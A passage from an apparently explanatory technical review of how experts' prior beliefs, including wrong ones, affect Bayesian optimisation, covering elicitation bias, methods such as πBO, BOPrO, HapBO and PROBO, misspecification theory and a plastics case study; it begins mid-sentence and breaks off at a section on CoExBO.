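The wording of a question can shift the answer too. Suppose a researcher asks one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, asks another the same about $30,000, and then asks both to estimate the average price. Based on earlier experiments, Kahneman and Klein would expect the groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. This effect is called anchoring, and people confidently deny that it has affected them. Researchers have also found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property sales. If the same ratio held for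 the chemist, asking her first about 80 °C rather than 40 °C could move the centre of her prior by up to 20 °C. Nobody appears to have measured this in optimisation, but a default value on a screen could easily act as an anchor.

*Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* lists feedback, and prompting experts to consider more information, among the ways of reducing bias that have consistent support. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, takes a different approach and tests the experts. Mixed in with the real questions are seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know and the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If she is well calibrated, the truth should land in those bands 5, 45, 45 and 5% of the time.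 Write p for these expected shares, s for the actual shares and N for the number of seed questions. The analyst computes

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

For a calibrated expert, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a value at least as large as hers.

With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of 0.62. An expert with five in every band, whose 90% ranges contained the true value only half the time, gets about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies the calibration score by a second score for how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ranges. The product sets the expert's weight in the pooled answer, and experts whose calibration score falls below a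 cutoff get no weight.

The chemist's seed questions could be about the best temperatures for reactions that her colleagues have already optimised. Mikkola and colleagues recommend this kind of check when an expert's knowledge may be vague. But Kahneman and Klein describe expert skill as uneven, so a good score on familiar reactions is weak evidence of how well she will judge an unfamiliar one. In a new field, there may also be few solved problems to ask about.

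### Comparisons instead of numbers

If experts struggle with numbers, an algorithm could ask them only which of two options is better. Huang and colleagues build on the common view that people are poor at judging absolute magnitudes and much better at comparing two instances. They suggest that a materials scientist may find it extremely difficult to compute a molecule's potential energy but easier to say which of two molecules is more stable. They cite earlier research for this view but do not test it themselves.

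Their method questions the expert before the search begins. An algorithm picks pairs of options whose comparison should be most informative and fits a neural network g to the answers, using

P(expert ranks x above x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g(x) − g(x′)))).

The function g reconstructs the expert's mental picture of the objective function. It captures which options she thinks are better, but not how many percentage points better. A second network, which models the real measurements, shares most of its layers with g, so it starts with the shape the expert described. Training gives her answers and the measurements equal weight at first, but by the 50th trial the weight on her answers has fallen to about 7.5%.

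Huang and colleagues first tried this with five simulated experts. Each expert's beliefs were the true function plus a smooth random distortion, whose size determined the share of comparisons the expert got right, from 50% (chance) to 90%. Each expert answered 100 comparisons before a 50-trial search. They used four test functions, one with a single variable, two with two variables and one with ten, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

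With experts who were at least 60% accurate, the search did no worse after 50 trials than standard Bayesian optimisation, and the gains were much larger in the early trials. With the 80% expert, the speed-up ranged from none to 25-fold, depending on the function. The 50% expert made the search worse than having no expert, because it answered consistently from a definite but false picture rather than at random. Cutting the number of comparisons to ten also made the search worse than standard Bayesian optimisation. The researchers think this was probably because the network overfitted the few answers it had.

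The human participants were eight students with no previous knowledge of the test functions. Each student saw a three-dimensional plot and a heat map of a two-variable function for two minutes. The plots then disappeared, and the student answered 25 questions, with no time limit, about which of two marked points had the higher value. Average accuracy on the three functions tested was 71.5, 70 and 76.5%, and individual scores ranged from 52 to 88%. Someone who guesses will get 17 or more of 25 right about one time in twenty, and eight of the 24 scores were no higher than 17. As a group, though, the students clearly remembered something useful. Huang and colleagues report that searches using the students' answers were markedly faster than standard Bayesian optimisation over 20 trials.

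People can pass on a rough memory of a shape through 25 comparisons, and this can improve an algorithm's search. The experiment doesn't show whether comparisons work better than numbers, because nobody asked the students for numbers. A fair test would ask the same people both kinds of question and run the same search on each set of answers. The experiment is also weak evidence about working experts, because the students had seen the correct answer two minutes earlier and their mistakes were lapses of memory. A chemist who has never seen the yield curve makes mistakes that come from theory and from other reactions, and these are likely to be in the same direction across comparisons.

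Suppose the chemist who believes yields peak at 60 °C always prefers whichever temperature is closer to 60, but yields actually peak at 95 °C and fall off evenly on both sides. Even if she never answered carelessly, she would be right on only 44.5% of pairs drawn at random between 20 and 120 °C, which is worse than the worst of the five simulated experts.

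## Wrong beliefs about where the best solution lies

The chemist's bell curve around 60 °C gives each temperature a probability of being the best one. This is a prior over the optimum, written π(x). It is easy to state because it contains no yields, but that also makes it hard to combine with the surrogate model, which consists entirely of beliefs about yields. No simple formula merges the two, so BOPrO and πBO instead let the prior influence the score that picks the next trial, and they weaken that influence as the trials go by.

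### How the belief fades

Souza and colleagues built BOPrO, the older of the two methods. At trial t it computes, for every option x,

g(x) = π(x) · M(x)^(t/γ).

Here π runs from 0 to 1, and M(x) is the surrogate model's probability that x would reach the level of the best 5% of results so far. The constant γ, which the paper calls β, is normally 10. As t grows, so does the power on M, and the model counts for more. Souza and colleagues call g a pseudo-posterior, because it plays the part of an updated belief but doesn't come from Bayes' rule. They define a matching quantity for bad options,

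b(x) = (1 − π(x)) · (1 − M(x))^(t/γ),

and run the trial with the highest ratio of g to b.

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, reduced the idea to a one-line change in an ordinary optimiser. They take a standard acquisition function a(x) and choose the option with the highest value of

a(x) · π(x)^(γ/t).

The exponent is 1 at trial γ, so the prior is used there exactly as specified. It has more influence before that trial and less after it. They point out that without the exponent, a badly chosen prior would slow the search permanently.

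The two rules are closer than they look. Raising every option's score to the same positive power leaves the ranking unchanged, and raising BOPrO's ratio g/b to the power γ/t gives

[π(x)/(1 − π(x))]^(γ/t) · M(x)/(1 − M(x)).

So BOPrO also multiplies a score from the model by a belief that fades with the power γ/t, except that it works with odds.

In both methods the exponent depends only on the trial number, so true and false beliefs fade at the same rate. The results can outweigh a belief only through the other factor, the model's score. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, more precise measurements correct a false belief sooner.

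### When the search reaches 95 °C

Suppose the acquisition score stays fixed at 1.0 for 95 °C and 0.4 for 60 °C, so that without a prior the chemist would try 95 °C. Her prior, scaled to a peak of 1, is 1 at 60 °C and 0.01 at 95 °C, and γ is 10. The combined score at 60 °C is always 0.4, because 1 to any power is 1. At 95 °C it is 0.01^(10/t), which is 0.01 at trial 10, 0.158 at trial 25, 0.398 at trial 50 and 0.405 at trial 51. The score for 95 °C is therefore not the higher of the two until trial 51, and with a budget of 25 runs she never tries it.

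In general the switch comes at the first trial t greater than

γ · ln(π(60)/π(95)) / ln(a(95)/a(60)).

The waiting time is proportional to γ and to the logarithm of the ratio between the two prior values. For a bell-curve prior, that logarithm is (95 − 60)² divided by twice the squared standard deviation, so if a more confident expert halves the standard deviation, the waiting time quadruples.

| Standard deviation of her bell curve around 60 °C | First trial at which 95 °C wins, γ = 10 | The same, γ = 2.5 |
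|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 8 | 2 |
| 15 °C | 30 | 8 |
| 11.5 °C (a prior of about 0.01 at 95 °C) | 51 | 13 |
| 3 °C | 743 | 186 |

The last column uses a γ of 2.5 because Hvarfner and colleagues set γ to a tenth of the planned number of trials, which here is 25. This sensible precaution moves the switch from trial 51 to trial 13. Under this setting, a prior of 0.01 delays the switch until about halfway through any budget. But a chemist who states a standard deviation of 3 °C would have to run more than seven times her planned number of trials before the switch.

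In a real search, each run near 60 °C leaves less to discover there, so the acquisition score falls and recovery can come sooner. If the score around 60 °C had dropped to 0.15 by trial 25, 95 °C would already be ahead. At trial 10, 95 °C would be ahead only if that score had dropped below 0.01. A real search also has more than two temperatures to choose from. In a one-variable illustration by Hvarfner and colleagues, the search spreads outwards from the prior's peak before it leaves the region.

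Both methods first use part of the budget on trials drawn from the prior itself. BOPrO draws one more of these trials than there are variables, so with ten variables and a bad prior, it makes 11 runs in the wrong region before the results influence where it searches.

### Tests with misleading priors

Souza and colleagues put a very narrow prior on the worst point they found by random sampling, in four test problems with two to eight variables. Over 200 trials, repeated five times, the search started slowly but finished with regret similar to that of BOPrO without a prior. The fading rule may not fully explain this recovery, since their implementation also has a 10% chance at each step of trying a random point, so about 20 of the 200 trials were chosen without using the prior.

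Hvarfner and colleagues ran a similar test on three problems with two, six and eight variables. Their misleading prior was a bell curve centred on the worst point, with a standard deviation of 1% of each variable's range. After 100 trials, averaged over 20 runs, πBO had recovered to about the same regret as Spearmint, a standard Bayesian optimiser. Spearmint also began with one bad trial, because they had given it the prior's peak as one of its starting points. A higher γ slowed πBO's recovery but generally improved results when the prior was good.

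This may not reassure someone with only 25 runs. Hvarfner and colleagues cite a survey that puts the typical deep-learning budget below 50 full trainings, but their proof that the damage disappears covers only the long run. They also warn that a high γ relative to the number of trials could reinforce a user's beliefs, by finding improvements only in the region the user already favours. *HapBO* compares its own method with πBO over 16 trials on 40 tuning tasks for machine-learning models. πBO matched HapBO's final performance when the prior was good but was less robust when it was misleading. The test is not neutral, because the researchers were comparing πBO with their own method, but 16 trials is much closer to a laboratory budget than 100.

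Centring the prior on the worst point probably also helped πBO to recover. Hvarfner and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to the prior everywhere to stop rounding from producing a zero, which no number of trials could undo. If the prior peaks at 1 and only this constant remains at some option, then with γ at 10 the rule multiplies that option's score by 0.004 at trial 50 and by 0.06 at trial 100. These penalties are still heavy, so the search probably recovered because the model's scores near the prior's peak had fallen sharply. They would fall more slowly around a plausible mistake such as the chemist's 60 °C. Souza and colleagues' test with a prior pointing at a local optimum is closer to her case, but it had only one variable.

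The most realistic evidence comes from priors that were not deliberately made wrong. Souza and colleagues asked a developer of Spatial, a programming language for designing specialised chips, to state priors for three designs and to configure each design by hand. The developer was not involved in writing the paper. BOPrO's best designs ran 2.68, 1.06 and 10.4 times as fast as the developer's, so at least one of the developer's choices was far from the optimum. The priors still helped. On the third design, BOPrO finished with a chip 1.28 times as fast as the one from HyperMapper, an optimiser that used no prior, and on the other two it reached good designs sooner.

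The developer's choices did not always match the priors. In one design, the hand-made configuration gave three of the seven settings values that had the lowest, or joint lowest, prior probability. Souza and colleagues don't comment on this. One possible reason is that every design had to fit on the chip, and a value that looked good on its own might not have fit in combination with the others. Separate priors for each setting can't express that constraint.

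### Regions instead of curves

An expert who can't draw a bell curve may still be able to name a promising region. Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2024) designed *HypBO* to use such regions, which they call hypotheses. The algorithm searches both the proposed regions and the full range of options, and it relies less on a region as results contradict it. If the chemist proposes 50 to 70 °C, some runs will go there and others can go anywhere between 20 and 120 °C.

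Fading by evidence has an advantage over fading by trial number because it can reduce a bad hypothesis's influence without weakening a good one. But the chemist's runs between 50 and 70 °C would give yields around 62%, which look poor only once a run elsewhere has done better. Her recovery from the wrong belief therefore depends on how soon the other part of the search gets near 95.

*HapBO* tested HypBO with both good and bad hypotheses on its 40 tuning tasks. A language model guessed the best settings, with a confidence for each, and HypBO searched boxes around the guesses. HypBO finished behind HapBO with both kinds of hypothesis. The tests ran HypBO's public code unmodified but gave it one starting point instead of the five its designers use. This result also doesn't mean that a bad hypothesis made HypBO worse than a search with no hypothesis.

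### Beliefs in ordinary language

HapBO lets the expert write a sentence instead of a distribution. A language model reads the sentence together with a description of the problem, and rewrites it in a small formal vocabulary with terms for a peak, a trend, a trade-off between two variables or a region to avoid. A fixed program then converts the result into a function π(x) between 0 and 1 and a trust level α between 0.1 and 0.9. During the search, HapBO multiplies each option's acquisition score by

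(1 − α) + α · π(x).

This multiplier never fades, but it can't fall below 1 − α, and α was 0.325 in most of the experiments. With that value and the scores from the temperature example, 95 °C gets 1.0 × 0.678 = 0.678 against 0.4 for 60 °C, so the chemist would try 95 °C on the first trial at which the model gave those scores. If α were above about 0.61, 60 °C would score higher.

Stated confidence, multiplied by a weight for the source of the belief, sets α. The weight is 0.65 for the language model's own domain knowledge and 1 for an expert's statement. If the chemist says she is very confident, α becomes 0.9 and the score at 95 °C drops to 0.109. The search will then stay near 60 °C until the score there falls below 0.109. The protection is therefore weakest when an expert is confident and wrong, which is common if Kahneman and Klein are right that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

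A language model can mistranslate an expert's belief into a prior even when the belief is correct. The researchers measured this on four mathematical test functions with 6 to 15 variables. They gave the model an equation, controlling how closely it resembled the true function, and presented it as the expert's belief. They then compared the resulting prior with both the equation and the true function.

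| Correlation of the equation with the truth | Correlation of the prior with the equation | Correlation of the prior with the truth | Value of π at the true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Most of the detail in an accurate belief was lost when it was converted into a prior for the algorithm. In the worst case, a function of seven variables, the equation had a correlation of 0.90 with the true function, but the prior had a correlation of only 0.12. The prior also gave the true optimum a value of 0.00. An expert who had stated that equation would have been nearly right, but could not have noticed the problem without inspecting the prior.

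On these functions, though, the loss did little harm. Four commercial language models translated the accurate equations more faithfully than the open model used in the main experiments, but the final regret was between 0.044 and 0.048 with all five, compared with 0.228 for a search without a prior. This is probably because the search mainly needs the prior's peak to be in roughly the right place. With the accurate equations, the priors had an average value of 0.90 at the equation's best point.

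The same functions were used to test beliefs of different quality, with correlations to the true function of about 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. HapBO had the lowest regret at every level, though its lead over methods without a prior shrank as the belief got worse. This is a good result for vague or uninformative beliefs, but a belief with a correlation of 0.1 is nearly unrelated to the truth, and the chemist's is worse because its correlation is negative. If she thinks yields fall off evenly on both sides of 60 °C, but they actually do so around 95 °C, the correlation over the range 20 to 120 °C is about −0.24.

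To test actively misleading beliefs, the researchers reused the 40 tuning tasks and put the prior on each task's worst configuration. Only BORA, in which a language model can propose regions during the search, recovered better than HapBO. The researchers don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that BORA's language model receives the results and can drop a bad idea, whereas HapBO fixes the belief before the first trial. They list this fixed belief as a limitation, and acknowledge that a misleading prior can still make HapBO perform worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the budget is small.

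The comparison was slightly uneven because methods that read text received a deliberately misleading description of the task, while a program inserted HapBO's false prior directly. This bypassed HapBO's own translation step, so the test can't show how its language model would handle a mistaken sentence from a real expert.

A further experiment on these tasks varied α while keeping the prior the same. With a good prior, every value from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the final regret by roughly 55% compared with a search without a prior, so extra trust in the prior made almost no difference. With the misleading prior, the final regret rose as α rose. The researchers caution that more trust may help on other problems.

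A language model can also supply the false belief. In one task, the search had 12 trials to find which electrode on a rat's motor cortex produced the strongest response in a hindlimb muscle. The electrodes that the language model picked as its single best guess were on average worse than the average electrode, and a prior built from its knowledge alone did not improve on ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The researchers then added one sentence from an expert, who said that the top row and the two outer columns of the array usually work best. With that sentence, the search matched the final result of ordinary Bayesian optimisation in less than half of the 12 trials.

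## Wrong or unhelpful beliefs about how the system behaves

An expert who doesn't know the best temperature for a reaction may still know that its yield changes gradually, that it rarely exceeds 70%, or how a similar reaction behaved last year. These beliefs go into the surrogate model, which predicts the whole yield curve. πBO reduces the influence of a prior over the optimum on a fixed schedule, but assumptions in the surrogate model have no such schedule and keep their influence wherever there are too few nearby measurements to correct them.

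### What an expert can set

The simplest thing to set is the prior mean. If the expert supplies a function m(x) in place of a constant, the model adds a correction from the data to her function. Far from the temperatures she has tried, that correction is close to zero, and the model predicts whatever she said. Even a constant mean has a large effect on the search. Take the chemist's single run, 62% at 60 °C, with s at 15 points, ℓ at 15 °C and β^(1/2) at 2:

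| Constant prior mean | Predicted yield at 95 °C | Temperature of the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.1% | 48 or 72 °C |
| 50% | 50.8% | 39 or 81 °C |
| 70% | 69.5% | 120 °C |

A pessimistic mean keeps the search close to the one good result (62%), because the model predicts poor results everywhere else. An optimistic mean makes that same result look disappointing and sends the next run to the far end of the range. A mean function with a more detailed shape may also come to dominate as the search goes on. *Domain Knowledge Injection in Bayesian Search for New Materials* (Xie, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this happened with a customised mean and made the results worse.

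An expert can choose the wrong type of kernel. For example, the squared exponential kernel assumes a very smooth curve, which is wrong for a reaction whose yield collapses once the catalyst decomposes. The expert can also choose the right type of kernel but give it the wrong length-scale.

The chemist can also choose the wrong input features, the variables that the model receives. If the age of the catalyst affects the yield but the chemist leaves it out, the model will treat the differences it causes between runs at the same temperature as noise. Including variables that hardly matter, such as stirring speed in the earlier example, can slow the search.

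She may also supply historical data. Suppose she adds ten runs from last year's reaction, which peaked at 60 °C, as though they came from the new one. The algorithm treats them as measurements of the new reaction, so it assigns low uncertainty to a curve that nobody has measured for that reaction. Xie and colleagues mention a more cautious way to use old results in reaction optimisation, in which past predictions weight the acquisition function and the new data set is unchanged.

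Of these choices, the parameters of the mean mattered most in the experiments Rodemann and Augustin (2024) reported in *Imprecise Bayesian optimization*. They varied the mean and the kernel on 50 standard test functions with one to seven variables. Each search had ten random starting points and 20 further trials, and they repeated it 40 times. For each function, they measured how much the best and worst settings of each component differed in performance over the course of the search. They scaled the figures so that four equally important components would score 50 each. The parameters of the mean scored 78, the type of kernel 68, the type of mean function 42, and the parameters of the kernel 11.

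Rodemann and Augustin acknowledge that these scores depend on how widely they varied each component. They consider the comparison between the two sets of parameters valid because they changed both by the same factors. The low score for kernel parameters suggests that a wrong length-scale usually does little harm on test functions like these. It can still do a lot of harm when the best option lies in a gap between runs.

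### When the model assumes too smooth a curve

Suppose the chemist's reaction has a narrow peak at 95 °C, where the yield reaches 90%. She has made three runs, which gave 62% at 60 °C, 60% at 80 °C and 60% at 110 °C. She believes that yield changes slowly with temperature and sets the length-scale to 60 °C, when 15 °C or less would suit this curve better. With a prior mean of 50% and no noise, the model predicts the following at 95 °C:

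| Length-scale | Predicted yield at 95 °C | Standard deviation | Distance of the true yield from the prediction | Score at 95 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 59.1% | 8.5 points | 3.6 standard deviations | 76.2 |
| 30 °C | 59.6% | 1.6 points | 18 standard deviations | 62.9 |
| 60 °C | 59.5% | 0.2 points | 139 standard deviations | 60.0 |

The predicted yield hardly changes, but the uncertainty almost disappears. The formula for σ²(x) contains the temperatures of the runs but not their results, so a small standard deviation at 95 °C means only that there are runs the kernel treats as nearby. It treats them as nearby because the chemist believes the curve changes slowly, although she made no measurements in the 30-degree gap between runs.

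In the last row, the score at 95 °C is lower than the 62% she already has at 60 °C, so the search does not select that temperature. More runs elsewhere can only reduce the standard deviation. Unless one of them gives a surprising result, the search will stop with 62% as its best yield.

Software often re-estimates the length-scale from the data, but that does not help here because the three yields are nearly equal, as a slow-changing curve would predict. They are about seven times as probable under a length-scale of 60 °C as under 15 °C. A single run at 95 °C would reverse this result, but the algorithm has no reason to choose that run. Xie and colleagues describe a similar problem in materials science, where very good mixtures are rare. Most surrogate models there smooth over the optimum or predict too high a value near it, and the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

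Understating smoothness is a milder mistake. With a length-scale of 5 °C, each run tells the model little about temperatures more than a few degrees away, so the chemist pays for many extra runs, but the model does not hide the peak from her. (Methods for safe search also rely on smoothness assumptions, and for them an overstated length-scale can lead to an accident.)

### The long-run cost of the wrong class of curves

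Bogunovic and Krause (2021) analyse this harm theoretically in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. The algorithm assumes a kernel and a number B, which together define the class of curves whose complexity, as measured by the kernel, is at most B. A curve that wiggles faster than is typical under the kernel has high complexity. The true objective function may lie outside the class, but some curve in the class must be within ε of it at every option. For example, if ε is 3 percentage points, the class contains a curve that is never more than 3 points from the true yield.

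Standard confidence bounds are no longer valid here, so Bogunovic and Krause widen them. At trial t, their algorithm multiplies σ(x) by

β_t + ε√t/√λ

where the usual method has β_t alone. The extra term covers the largest shift that errors of size ε can cause in the posterior mean. It grows with t because every new measurement may be off in the same direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret over T trials is then at most a constant times

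B√(γ_T T) + √((ln(1/δ) + γ_T) γ_T T) + εT√γ_T.

As before, γ_T is the most information that T measurements could give. For the squared exponential kernel, the first two terms grow more slowly than T, so their contribution per trial shrinks towards zero. The last term contributes ε√γ_T per trial, which never shrinks. The average loss can therefore be expected to vanish if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong by ε, the guarantee stops improving once the loss is roughly of that size.

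This algorithm requires ε as an input, and someone who has misjudged the kernel is unlikely to know by how much. If they use the ordinary upper confidence bound instead, the proof fails because the model may underestimate the best option by an amount proportional to its uncertainty about that option, and the search may never go near enough to reduce that uncertainty.

Bogunovic and Krause therefore propose another algorithm that does not use ε. It works in rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more trials. Within a round, it tries the option about which the model is most uncertain and ignores the results until the round ends. It then discards every option whose upper confidence bound lies below the highest lower bound, and starts again from the prior. It may discard the true optimum, but they prove that an option nearly as good survives each round. The guarantee is the same as before, up to logarithmic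 factors. However, the algorithm spends its trials on uncertain options, including ones that look poor, which is hard to justify when only 25 trials are available.

In general, even a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the lasting loss. For example, a yield might be zero at every temperature except one exact value, where it is ε. No sequence of trials will hit that value except by luck, and every trial that misses it loses ε. The argument is sound, but no chemist would meet such a curve, and the loss has little to do with a bad choice of kernel, since the right kernel wouldn't help either.

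For many real curves the loss need not last. Bogunovic and Krause point out that with the squared exponential and other flexible kernels, the class can approximate any continuous curve as closely as one likes if B is large enough. A larger B increases the first term of the bound, but that term shrinks as the search continues. So an expert who is unsure about smoothness can choose a large enough B from the start, accepting a slower search in return for a smaller permanent error.

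Rodemann and Augustin prove a related result for a wrong prior mean. They assume that the true function is a draw from a Gaussian process, and that the wrong mean makes the model's predictions always too high or always too low. The regret bound then includes a term that grows with the accumulated error. They describe the bound's growth as linear, which is faster than with a correct mean. The bound grows at the usual slower rate if the error at each option never exceeds the model's standard deviation there. With one run and s at 15 points, a constant mean that is wrong by 10 points meets this condition. These are upper bounds, so a search with a bad mean may do much better.

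### A wrong prior on a short budget

All of these guarantees describe long searches. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study how much a wrong prior harms performance over a fixed number of trials, H. They point out that the usual guarantee, which requires only that the prior give the truth some small probability, is uninformative when H is small. Their example is a news site that has a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves.

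The algorithm they study is Thompson sampling. Before each trial, it draws one possible yield curve at random from its current beliefs and tries the option that is best on that curve. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that nature draws the real curve from a true prior P, while the algorithm uses a wrong prior P′. They measure the gap between the two by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to any single event. If this distance is ε and yields on any one curve differ by at most B, the expected total reward changes by at most

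2H²εB.

H is squared because of two separate effects. The wrong prior changes the search with a probability of at most 2Hε, because it could alter a choice on any of the H trials. If it does, the search can lose up to B on each of the H trials.

If H is 25 and B is 100 percentage points, the chemist can't lose more than 2,500 points in total. The bound is 125,000ε, so it is informative only if ε is below 0.02. Even a small error in her prior can exceed that limit. Suppose the possible yield curves differ only in where they peak, and her prior for the peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 °C. Shifting its centre by 1 °C gives a total variation distance of 0.027. A shift that small would hardly hurt a real search, but the theorem no longer rules out a total failure.

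When there are many more options than trials and ε is much smaller than 1/H, Simchowitz and colleagues can construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, with yields between 0 and 1. That is a quarter of the upper bound, so no general theorem that measures error in this way can give a much tighter one. A better guarantee would have to use facts about the particular kind of mistake. The result covers only Bayesian algorithms for which small changes in belief cause small changes in what they try, such as those that choose by drawing samples from their beliefs.

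They also suggest learning the prior from earlier tasks of the same kind, which uses historical data more carefully than adding old runs to new ones. In a simulation with six options and ten trials per task, algorithms that learned the prior soon outperformed one with a fixed wrong prior. Learning how the options' rewards were correlated helped further, though it can take many tasks. Their guarantee for a normal prior with unknown correlations requires a number of past tasks that grows with the fourth power of the number of options, and few laboratories have records of that many tasks.

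### Eleven features and fifty records

*When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which extra knowledge appeared to ruin a search. The task was to mix a plastic for thin food bags from new polypropylene, recycled plastic, a filler and an additive called an impact modifier. The engineers wanted a melt flow rate close to 10 g per 10 minutes, which makes the material easy to process. They also required a stiffness of at least 1,500 MPa and an impact strength of at least 8 kJ/m². These two limits were hard to meet together because recipes with high impact strength tended to be too flexible.

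The engineers first worked without an algorithm. They made 25 recipes in batches of ten, seven and eight over two days. Two recipes, both in the last batch, met the limits, and the best flow rate was 6.65.

The engineers supplied records of 430 earlier experiments for the Bayesian optimiser. Weichert and colleagues kept those with documented materials and matching production settings, which left 50 after cleaning. These experiments had used different plastics and fillers, so the researchers added features from the suppliers' data sheets that described how each material should affect the quality measures. The features were meant to help the model relate one material to another and learn from the old records. With the four proportions, this made eleven inputs. The materials were fixed during the search, so only the proportions could vary.

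The researchers scored the optimiser's recipes without making them. They trained a separate predictive model on the 50 old records and the engineers' 25 experiments, and treated its predictions as results. Each optimiser run had the same budget and batch sizes as the engineers.

| Search | Inputs to the model | Outcome | Best flow rate (target 10) | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | none | 2 of 25 recipes met both limits | 6.65 | laboratory |
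| Run 1 | 11 | no feasible candidate found | none | none |
| Run 2 | 11 | impact-strength limit met once | 5.60 | model trained on 75 records |
| Run 3 | 11 | impact-strength limit met once | 5.90 | model trained on 75 records |
| Run 4 | 4 | 10 of 25 recipes met both limits | 6.13 | model trained on 25 records |

Run 1 failed before the software proposed any recipes. The acquisition function multiplied each recipe's score by its probabilities of meeting the stiffness and impact strength limits, and the software could not find a region where both probabilities were above zero. None of the 50 old records met both limits, and only two met the impact strength limit. In run 2, the researchers loosened the limits step by step for the first two batches until the software could propose recipes. In run 3, they used the first two batches to look for high impact strength alone, then restored the stiffness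 limit for the last batch.

Before run 4, they dropped the data-sheet features and kept only the four proportions. They blame the earlier failures on having too many dimensions for so little data, and on Bayesian optimisation's known tendency to oversample the edges of the search space, where the model is most uncertain. They conclude that extra knowledge and data help only if they don't complicate the underlying goal.

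This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. When the researchers dropped the features, they also replaced the predictive model that scored the recipes, cutting its data from 75 records to the engineers' 25. They had found that the old model could predict high impact strength only near three recipes the engineers had already made, so it may have wrongly predicted that good recipes would fail in runs 2 and 3. Run 4 also began with ten random recipes, and the optimiser can't be credited with any of those that met the limits. A fair test would score both sets of features with the same predictive model and start both searches from the same recipes.

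It is also unclear whether run 4 beat the engineers. Weichert and colleagues say it did, because it found more recipes within the limits. But the engineers measured their two recipes in a laboratory, while the optimiser's ten are predictions. The optimiser did worse on the goal itself, a flow rate of 10, with 6.13 against the engineers' 6.65. That difference means little, because the new predictive model's typical error for flow rate was 4.13 in tests that left out one experiment at a time.

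Even if the data sheets were accurate, the features may have slowed the search by giving the model more to learn than it could from 50 records. The old records are at least as likely to be the cause, because they contained almost no examples of success. Weichert and colleagues think this lack of successes was probably what slowed run 1.

### Features from an expert's comparisons

*Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (Arun Kumar, Shilton and colleagues, 2024) adds features differently. It starts from the observation that experts often reason about properties that nobody measures. Its example is a spacecraft shield made of two plates, in which the front plate should shatter incoming debris and the back plate should absorb the fragments. An engineer can look at images of two damaged shields and say which front plate shattered the debris better, though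 she couldn't give a number for it.

Their method, BOAP, asks the expert to compare pairs of designs on each such property. A Gaussian process turns the comparisons into an estimated value of the property for every possible design, scaled from 0 to 1. The main surrogate model then receives these estimates as extra inputs. Where an estimate is uncertain, the method increases the length-scale of that input, which reduces the input's effect on the predictions. The plastics study made no such local adjustment to its data-sheet features.

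BOAP also keeps an ordinary surrogate model with no expert input. Before each trial, it compares how well the two models predict the data and uses the better one to select the next trial. Arun Kumar and colleagues argue that, if predictive fit reliably identifies the better model in the long run, the regret bound is that of the better model. If neither model consistently fits better, the bound is that of the worse one. The assumption about fit is the weak point because which model fits better depends on where in the search space the runs are, as with the chemist's two false hypotheses.

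BOAP outperformed standard Bayesian optimisation on three mathematical functions and on two battery-manufacturing problems built from published data. In these tests, a program made the comparisons instead of an expert. For the mathematical functions, it compared properties that the researchers took from parts of the formulas. For the batteries, it compared the true measured values of properties such as electrode thickness. The results show that the method can use accurate comparisons on relevant properties. A real expert might pick a property that has little to do with the goal. The expert would also need patience, because the five-variable function required 28 comparisons per property before the search began.

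### Assuming less

Rodemann and Augustin instead ask the expert for less. They argue that stronger prior assumptions make a search less flexible in where it explores. They are not satisfied with the common practice of estimating the prior mean from early data, because the mean also controls how far the search explores. The mean that predicts best may therefore not find the optimum soonest. A deliberately wrong mean can be faster, but nobody knows in advance which wrong value would help.

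Their method, PROBO, avoids choosing a single mean. It considers a whole set of Gaussian processes with the same kernel and different constant means, and computes the highest and lowest prediction that the set gives for each option. Near existing runs the predictions nearly agree, and far from them they can differ widely. For an objective to be maximised, the acquisition function is

μ(x) + τσ(x) + ρ(μ_high(x) − μ_low(x)).

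The first two terms are the ordinary upper confidence bound, with τ in place of β^(1/2). The last term adds a bonus, weighted by ρ, for options where the prediction depends heavily on the choice of mean. With the three means above, the chemist's prediction for 95 °C ranged from 32 to 70%, so the bonus would make PROBO more likely to measure there.

Rodemann and Augustin report that PROBO converged faster than standard Bayesian optimisation on a problem from graphene production. The test used a one-variable function fitted to data from 210 experiments. PROBO handles only one variable. Rodemann and Augustin suggest compressing larger problems into one dimension, but this requires further assumptions about which combinations of variables matter. Some of PROBO's advantage may also come from exploring more, which a user could achieve by raising τ.

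PROBO protects only against a wrong prior mean, because all the Gaussian processes in the set share a kernel that the user must still specify in full. In the example with three runs and a length-scale of 60 °C, changing the prior mean from 50 to 70% would move the prediction at 95 °C by less than 0.1 percentage points, so PROBO's bonus would be too small to send the search there.

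## Mistaken judgements given while the search runs

Some methods collect small judgements from the expert during the search, such as which of two proposed runs looks better, instead of asking for her beliefs before the first result arrives. She doesn't have to put her beliefs into numbers, and she can change her mind. But the algorithm's designers still have to make assumptions about how she judges, because the algorithm has to interpret each judgement.

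### Choosing between two candidates

Adachi and colleagues designed CoExBO to collect comparisons both before and during the search. With the settings they used in their tests, it works like this:

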